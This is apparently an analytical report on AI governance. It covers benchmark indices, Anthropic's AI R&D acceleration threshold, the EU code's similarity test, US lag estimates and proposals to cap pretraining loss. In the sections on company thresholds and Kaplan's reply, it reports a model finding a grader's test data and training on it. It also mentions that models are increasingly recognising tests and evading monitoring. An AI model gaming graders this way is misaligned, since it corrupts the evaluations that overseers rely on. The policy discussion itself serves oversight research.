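The threshold concerns models that automate AI research. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

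Anthropic previously took a model's failure on a set of research tasks as evidence that it could not automate research. By 2026, its models were passing nearly all of these tasks. One task asks the model to make a program run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup.

Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule anything out, so it looked at the pace of progress instead. If its models are not improving faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up the research. If they are, the company has to find out why. But AI could be speeding up research even when the models improve at a steady rate. If AI doubled the pace of research while slower growth in computing power halved it, the rate would not change.

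To measure the pace, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code for the ECI and added its own data. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have taken both kinds of test, so the link between the public and internal scores is weak. Anthropic then keeps only its own models that set a new AECI record, splits them at one chosen model, and fits a line to the scores on each side. The later slope divided by the earlier one shows how much progress has sped up. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the results for Mythos Preview:

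| Split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is weakly supported because only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, define the later line, and they came out about two months apart. At 67.4 points a year, the gain over two months is about 11 points, so if Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the true ratio would be nearer 3. Such an error is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed within weeks, was only about one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

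Still, two of the three ratios reach the doubling that the policy gives as its example. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its interviews indicated that people had made the advances behind the jump without much help from AI. The company withheld the details because they were commercially and scientifically sensitive. It also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models, and that several discoveries by the new model, first reported as major, had proved less significant when examined.

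Anthropic's argument from productivity depends on the exponent relating productivity to the pace of progress, which the system card doesn't give. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about fortyfold, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent would then be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With an exponent of 0.4, the factor would be 1.7, much closer to the threshold of 2.

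Although the AECI had prompted the question, the verdict rested mainly on the personal judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer concluded from the model's daily use inside the company that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

### The argument over what caused the bend

METR later reached a more worrying conclusion with more data. Between August and October it examined Anthropic's internal records, including results for unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models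 are included.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 at the central estimate and 2.4 at the top of the interval. The policy's threshold counts only acceleration from AI, and the data are compatible with it having been crossed or not.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying she thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report replaced simple threshold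 definitions with more detailed ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the AECI contributed to METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Because METR could publish the index, it is probably more prominent in the public argument than it was in METR's deliberations.

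*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation for the bend. The 2024 bend in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and nobody credited it to coding agents because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had no such bend in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's slow earlier progress may have inflated the estimate.

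Measuring a bend in an index more precisely wouldn't show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic has since proposed a more direct approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wants to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### Europe's shortcut for similar models

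Benchmark results have a more formal role in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a full assessment of a new model's systemic risks. A company can skip part of this work, including hiring outside evaluators, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already gone through the full assessment.

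The company has to show three things for each risk. First, it does not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. Second, the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on each relevant lightweight benchmark. Third, the company knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

Comparing the benchmarks one by one avoids a weakness of composite indices, in which a worse result in mathematics can hide a better one in virology. But the outcome then depends heavily on the size of the margin. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model and five benchmarks have independent random errors, the new model would score at or below the reference on all five only about 3% of the time. It would pass 42% of the time with a margin of one standard error of the difference, and 89% with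 a margin of two.

The code doesn't list the benchmarks or set the margin in points, so the company has considerable influence over the result. The company also benefits from a low score, which makes weak elicitation a bigger worry here than contamination. The reference model needs equally careful testing, because an inflated reference score would make a more capable successor look similar to it.

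Companies reason similarly outside the EU's process. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and that the catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low with the safeguards in place.

### How the US government counts months

CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, tells the public how far Chinese models trail American ones. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

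The method is like the ECI's, but it uses single questions instead of whole benchmarks and gives every question the same slope. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a subject. It converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Then it finds the date when the best American models were at the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

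On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point gap to GPT-5.5 means that on a task DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varied a lot between tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
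| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6, which is only about two months older, on all three mathematics tests in the evaluation. An official who looked only at mathematics would have seen a much shorter lag. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose also put its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months.

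The difference between the estimates of two and eight months is far larger than the statistical error. If the American frontier rose from about 800 to 1,260 points in eight months, it gained 58 points a month, so the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and used two that were not fully public. But the eight-month figure depends on a decision about which abilities matter, since hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly, each count for a fifth of the total.

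The Commerce Department also administers the export controls on AI chips, so the figure is relevant to the debate over them. However, CAISI makes no recommendation about exports in its report, and the controls are based on the performance of the chips, not the scores of models trained on them. Supporters of the controls can cite the eight-month lag as a sign that restrictions work, while opponents can reply that a gap of under a year does not justify the lost sales. Showing the effect of the controls would require an estimate of the lag without them.

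CAISI's tests of particular abilities are more useful for deciding how to handle a model. In a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable American models. They also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. A network defender can act on both findings. Kimi K3's position on the accompanying chart of overall hacking ability is less certain because it is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

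### Trend reports in Britain and beyond

The British government's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by UK AISI in December 2025, tracks biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and autonomy separately instead of combining them into one number. It estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and the institute revised this to 4.7 months the following February. A rule tied to the first estimate would have been out of date within a few months, but the institute only had to publish a new figure.

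The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with support from more than 30 countries, is more widely read among officials. Its second edition, from February 2026, uses benchmark results and the length of tasks models can complete as evidence of rapid progress, and warns that pre-release test results often fail to predict what models do in real use. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It may well influence how urgently ministers treat AI, but one could not trace a specific decision to a score in it.

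### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

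None of the four layers refers to an index, a benchmark score or an amount of compute. The Accord refers to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and in practice it covers whoever signed it. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Reuters reported in early December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, each company decides which tests its controls use and what result counts as a failure.

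The administration's other voluntary scheme, set up by the White House's June executive order, does depend on scores from the classified tests of hacking ability. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for developers of "covered frontier models" but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress (2026) describes the covered models only in general terms, as highly capable ones that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A developer can tell from this description that its best model is probably covered, but not how far a weaker one is from the threshold.

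### Company thresholds for particular abilities

Company safety frameworks define their thresholds by particular dangerous abilities, mostly in words, so a score on the AA Index or Arena can't show whether a model has crossed one. The tests used to assess those abilities can still have numerical cutoffs. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on long virology tasks as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two such tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91. On a virology test with images, experts averaged 0.221, and both models scored more than twice that. On a test of designing biological sequences, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of 57 people who work in the field in the US, but not the best of them.

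These thresholds inform a judgement about risk but do not replace it. A model that goes from 0.79 to 0.81 crosses the threshold without becoming noticeably more dangerous, and a threshold set at the expert average no longer separates models that all score well above it. The research tasks stopped separating models for the same reason. Models can also cheat on them. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained on it, so Anthropic discarded the affected attempts.

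Some companies act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Google's framework sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google had planned in advance how it would respond to such a score, and a false alarm would have done it relatively little harm.

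### Which scores work as triggers

A score is a de facto trigger if a different result would have led to a different decision. The EU code's similarity test fits this definition best. If a new model scores clearly higher than the reference model on one relevant benchmark, the company loses the shortcut and must do the full assessment. A low score does not guarantee the shortcut, because the other two conditions still apply. Google's alert threshold works similarly inside a single company.

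The AECI prompted an investigation but did not trigger a safeguard. If the slope ratio had been close to 1, Anthropic could have dismissed the idea of AI-driven acceleration more quickly. Ratios of up to 4.28 led the company to look for causes and lowered its confidence, but it based its verdict on how the model performed in daily work. The index might have mattered more if Anthropic had said beforehand what ratio would count as crossing the threshold and how it would separate AI's contribution from other factors.

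CAISI's estimates of lag in months and the British and international reports are supporting evidence that can change what officials believe, but no known duty or restriction begins at six months, eight months or any other value. The classified hacking benchmark is a real threshold because agencies use it to designate models, although the consequences are voluntary and the number is secret. The Accord contains no score that could trigger action, at least until the signatories have standards for what their auditors should measure.

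## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on development

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies began to call for limits on their own work, and they needed a way to tell when a model had reached one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a "much stronger" model helps build the next one. "Much stronger" is hard to apply without an agreed measure and margin. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Epoch AI puts the second model 4.8 points higher on the ECI, about four months of progress at the recent pace, but the two credible intervals overlap slightly. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have argued either that the wait applied or that it didn't.

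Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's call for evolving limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes its two principles: limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't.

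### Log-perplexity and the problem of tokens

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, depends on the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that a model gives to the *n* tokens of a text:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 40% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00. Their average is 2.07, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.

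The average depends on *n*, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 300-byte passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 75 for each. (A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an English letter usually takes up one.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 75 | 100 |
| Sum of the negative logarithms | 75 | 75 |
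| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model B appears much better only because its tokens are shorter and each one is easier to guess. Under a limit of 0.76 per token, B's developer would have to stop while A's could continue. Dividing by the number of bytes removes the difference, because the passage has 300 bytes however one cuts it:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

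Anthropic would be in the position of Model B. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would place them closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for this difference was easy.

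The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer and GPT-4o used the newer o200k, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.877 in the old units. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, so GPT-4o would be a modest improvement instead of nearly equal.

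Measuring loss per byte makes labs' results comparable only if they all use the same text. OpenAI has tested its models on code from its private codebase since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code is a good defence against contamination, because it can't enter the training data from the internet. According to the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's researchers trust this test so much that they joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). But nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, and Anthropic uses its own codebase in the same way. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than the other's, so one can compare the direction of the two loss curves but not their values.

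### What Pachocki proposed

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards and argued that they track something fundamental. In Pachocki's view, most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a text in about −log₂ *p* bits if the model assigns it probability *p*. At a loss of 0.25 nats per byte, a megabyte of code would fit into about 45 kilobytes. To predict well, a model has to learn the regularities in the text. If a document lists five prices and then gives the total, the best way to predict the total is to add up the prices.

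OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from what happened at these losses, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. The typical probability was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model at 0.76. These increases look small compared with the changes in what the models can do, and nothing in the formula makes one half a dangerous level.

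Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder in this window. Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Under the proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace work on safety.

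The compute laws require a developer that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations to file reports, whereas a developer that reached the first loss limit would have to stop. Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a measure because it would not change if a company found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

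*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The easiest to fix is the difficulty of comparing companies. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. The third party would still need access to the companies' raw pretrained models, which the public versions don't provide.

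Another weakness is that a loss value doesn't correspond to any particular ability that a developer could test for or guard against. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A safety team that learns its next model will have a loss of 0.70 can't tell whether to worry about virology, hacking or something else.

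The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. No model can predict text perfectly, since a programmer may have chosen a variable's name arbitrarily. If the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same reduction removes only 15%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore differ greatly in importance, and a developer can't tell from the loss how much room for improvement is left.

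The fourth weakness, that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns afterwards, became the main subject of Anthropic's reply.

### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a line with one bend to the data on OpenAI's models, excluding an unreleased internal one. On that line, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

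At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window, in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, it would take roughly three years. If negotiators assumed the older rate, the first company could pass a limit in that window before they had agreed on it.

With so few models, the size of the change depends on how one draws the line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range of four to ten times, depending on the method. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. The small sample may matter less than it seems, because every model was tested on the same easy and hard passages.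 It would matter more if the sample overrepresented one style of code that recent models predict well.

Ord also objected to the use of code. Recent models train on more of it, so they may have become better at predicting code without improving equally at everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the three correlated strongly. This makes an improvement specific to code less likely, though OpenAI's training data may have changed differently from that of open models.

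A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and cites Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That would make the old rate unusually slow and the new one unusually fast. If the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 has been around 0.04 a year, and OpenAI would need between one and two years to reach the window from there. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but regards it as the explanation to accept unless someone offers a better one.

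Anthropic's loss curve, which appeared on 4 December, fits this account fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A breakthrough in pretraining should have produced a sharp bend in both companies' curves, unless only OpenAI had found it.

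The bend also does not appear in measures of what finished models can do. Epoch AI still describes the top ECI score as rising in a straight line since September 2024, and METR's capability index has no break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, in which they can reason, check their work and try again. Improvement in this skill could raise benchmark scores for years with little change in loss, which is the pattern seen from 2023 to 2025. When the loss began to fall quickly, slower progress in using long answers might have hidden the effect on scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

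If they are right, neither measure can replace the other. Officials who watched only the ECI would have missed a large change in how OpenAI's models were developing, while the loss alone would have shown almost no progress during the years when models learned to reason.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and noted that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and AECI scores that Kaplan sets side by side. The public ECI, in the last column, comes from Epoch AI:

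| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pretrained models. Reinforcement learning then raised o3's AECI score to 22 points above GPT-4o's. On the public index the gap is 18 points, which is over a year of progress at the current pace. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI.

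The four models rank in the same order, with similar gaps, on the public scores, so the choice of the AECI doesn't favour Kaplan's argument, even though it is Anthropic's own index and is built partly on tests that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's models follow the pattern too. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, usually called 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI.

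The comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in the same table favours loss. Both models date from before OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to its general models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss therefore seems to work reasonably well for comparing models whose later training was similar. It fails when one model has had much more later training than another, and a limit on pretraining would give every company a reason to increase that training.

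This is why Kaplan fears that a limit could make development more dangerous. A company that could no longer improve its pretrained models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and, according to Anthropic's post, "that may be a more dangerous path". One plausible reason is that pretraining mainly teaches a model to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, including cheating that the grader doesn't detect. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, trained on a grader's test data to do better at a forecasting task. The word "may" is appropriate because nobody has compared the behaviour of two equally capable models, one with stronger pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, at the relevant scale.

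Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's measured loss. The composition of the training and the format of the test both affect it, even if nobody intends to cheat. As a crude example of deliberate cheating, Larsen and colleagues, like Ivanov, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

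A less obvious version would work nearly as well. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a billion to certain tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of these tokens adds 20.7 to the sum, and the average loss rises by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70, inside Pachocki's window, would appear to have a loss of 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to recover what its developer had suppressed. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. A company might switch to a training method that predicts several tokens at once, or adopt an unusual tokenizer for good technical reasons, and its loss would no longer mean the same thing. Even so, Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than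 most other possible measures for a limit. Companies can understate a benchmark result by testing carelessly, while raising the loss on a fixed text takes some deliberate work.

Kaplan proposes using several measures together instead. According to oaoage, they would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies. Kaplan also suggests a role for outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's two essays mentions such a role. Anthropic had already announced that it would let such evaluators monitor its own measures of the pace of AI development.

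These measures are closer to what people fear, since a model that can evade monitoring is a problem whatever its loss, but they are much harder to turn into a limit. METR's estimates of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic range widely even with access to internal records, whereas two engineers with the same model and the same text should calculate the same loss. A sensible policy would use loss as an early warning, since a developer can measure it during pretraining, and base the decision to stop or continue on tests of the finished model.

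### How much would a cap slow progress?

The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 prove that models can improve without a lower loss, but a few examples can't show how fast. Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, estimated this from 19 open-weights reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each pretrained model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

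ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The last coefficient, *c*, estimates how much higher a model scores than one with the same loss that came out a year earlier. The estimate was 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open model improved by 13.3 points a year, so gains at a fixed loss were about 52% of that improvement, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

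Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. Under a permanent cap, a year's improvement at the current pace would take about 1.9 years, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.9 years. This is a considerable gain for a policy meant to give safety research more time, but much less than the word "limit" suggests, because the models would keep improving indefinitely.

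The phrase "at most" holds only if work outside pretraining continues at its present rate or faster. It could well speed up, since pretraining researchers would move to reinforcement learning. But developers of open models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from better pretraining at other companies. A cap that also covered those companies would remove this source of improvement, and progress could then slow by more than half.

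The sample adds further uncertainty because nineteen models are too few to separate the effect of loss from that of release date easily, and newer models usually have lower loss. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the margin of error in every check. The choice between code, web text and other data hardly mattered, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a shared test.

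### Progress that waits behind the limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours slowing it down. They examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies stop training models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They would support even this version if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

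Their doubts about what happens outside pretraining go further than Ivanov's. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then probably help build even more capable systems despite the cap. They therefore think a lasting slowdown has to restrict more than perplexity.

They also worry about what they call an overhang, progress that companies have made but not yet used. A cap on loss stops a company from training a better model, but the company can still discover how to train one. Suppose researchers keep finding methods that halve the compute needed for a given loss every eight months, roughly the historical rate. After 16 months under a cap, the company could reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, or get four times as much effective compute from its existing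 chips. If the industry then relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, the next model could make much of the delayed progress in a single step. People would face a larger jump in ability than if development had never paused, and would have less time to study the models in between.

The unused methods could also leak. A rival country or company that stole them would benefit from the research without having agreed to the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a basic flaw in any scheme that restricts finished models but not the research behind them, and would rather cap companies' computing power.

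Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, meaning that companies could progress faster later. If companies moved computing power from research to other uses, they could move it back. If they waited before deploying a model, as Amodei proposes they do before using one in AI research, they would have a more capable model ready when the wait ended. A perplexity cap might create a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could still use their advances in later stages of training. An overhang makes the policy harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and this need not happen if the limit lasts or regulators lift it gradually.

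They would be much more enthusiastic about a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Such a rule would address the overhang directly, but it would lose much of the appeal of a loss limit, which is easy to verify. An auditor can measure a model's loss by running it on a fixed text. To check whether a company has stopped looking for better algorithms, the auditor would have to follow what its researchers, and increasingly its AI agents, are working on.

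## Writing a score into law

A limit on pretraining loss would be an agreement among a few companies, who could settle unclear points as they arose. A statute also has to work for companies that never agreed to it and would prefer to avoid it. If a legislature wanted to require an outside safety assessment of every model that scores at least 153 on the ECI, choosing the number would be easier than working out the rest of the statute.

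The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for AI legislation covers preemption, which would override state laws, in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess models.

### What the drafters have to settle

Drafters need to choose a version of the index, because Epoch AI refits the scores periodically and may revisit the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the law froze one version, new models would have to take the old tests even after most models scored near 100% on them. If the law followed the current version, Epoch AI, a private group, could change who has to comply by updating the index. US federal agencies can't follow the current version in their regulations. When they incorporate an outside document, they have to name a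 specific edition, and a later edition counts only after the agency amends the rule.

Updates to the rule can also face challenges in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to two recent changes in American law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. A legislature that wants an agency to replace the index or move the line should therefore grant both powers explicitly.

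A law could also define its threshold by a model instead of a number, for example "at least as capable as GPT-5". On the ECI, that threshold stays at 150 through every refit as long as GPT-5 remains a fixed point. This approach would have helped less when the AA Index changed in June 2026, because some models lost more points than others.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes that are discovered later. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers of the original FrontierMath and 40% for the hardest. Epoch AI rescaled the old scores and now prefers results from a corrected version. A developer whose model had crossed a legal threshold before such a correction would want to know whether the legal requirements still applied, so the statute needs a rule on recalculated scores.

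The choice of tester matters just as much. Epoch AI runs 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the remaining 14, most of them older tests. None of these organisations has a duty to keep its test running. The index also requires at least four usable results per model, so a company could keep a model out of the index by refusing testers access. The legislature could close this loophole by treating a large developer's untested model as if it exceeded the threshold.

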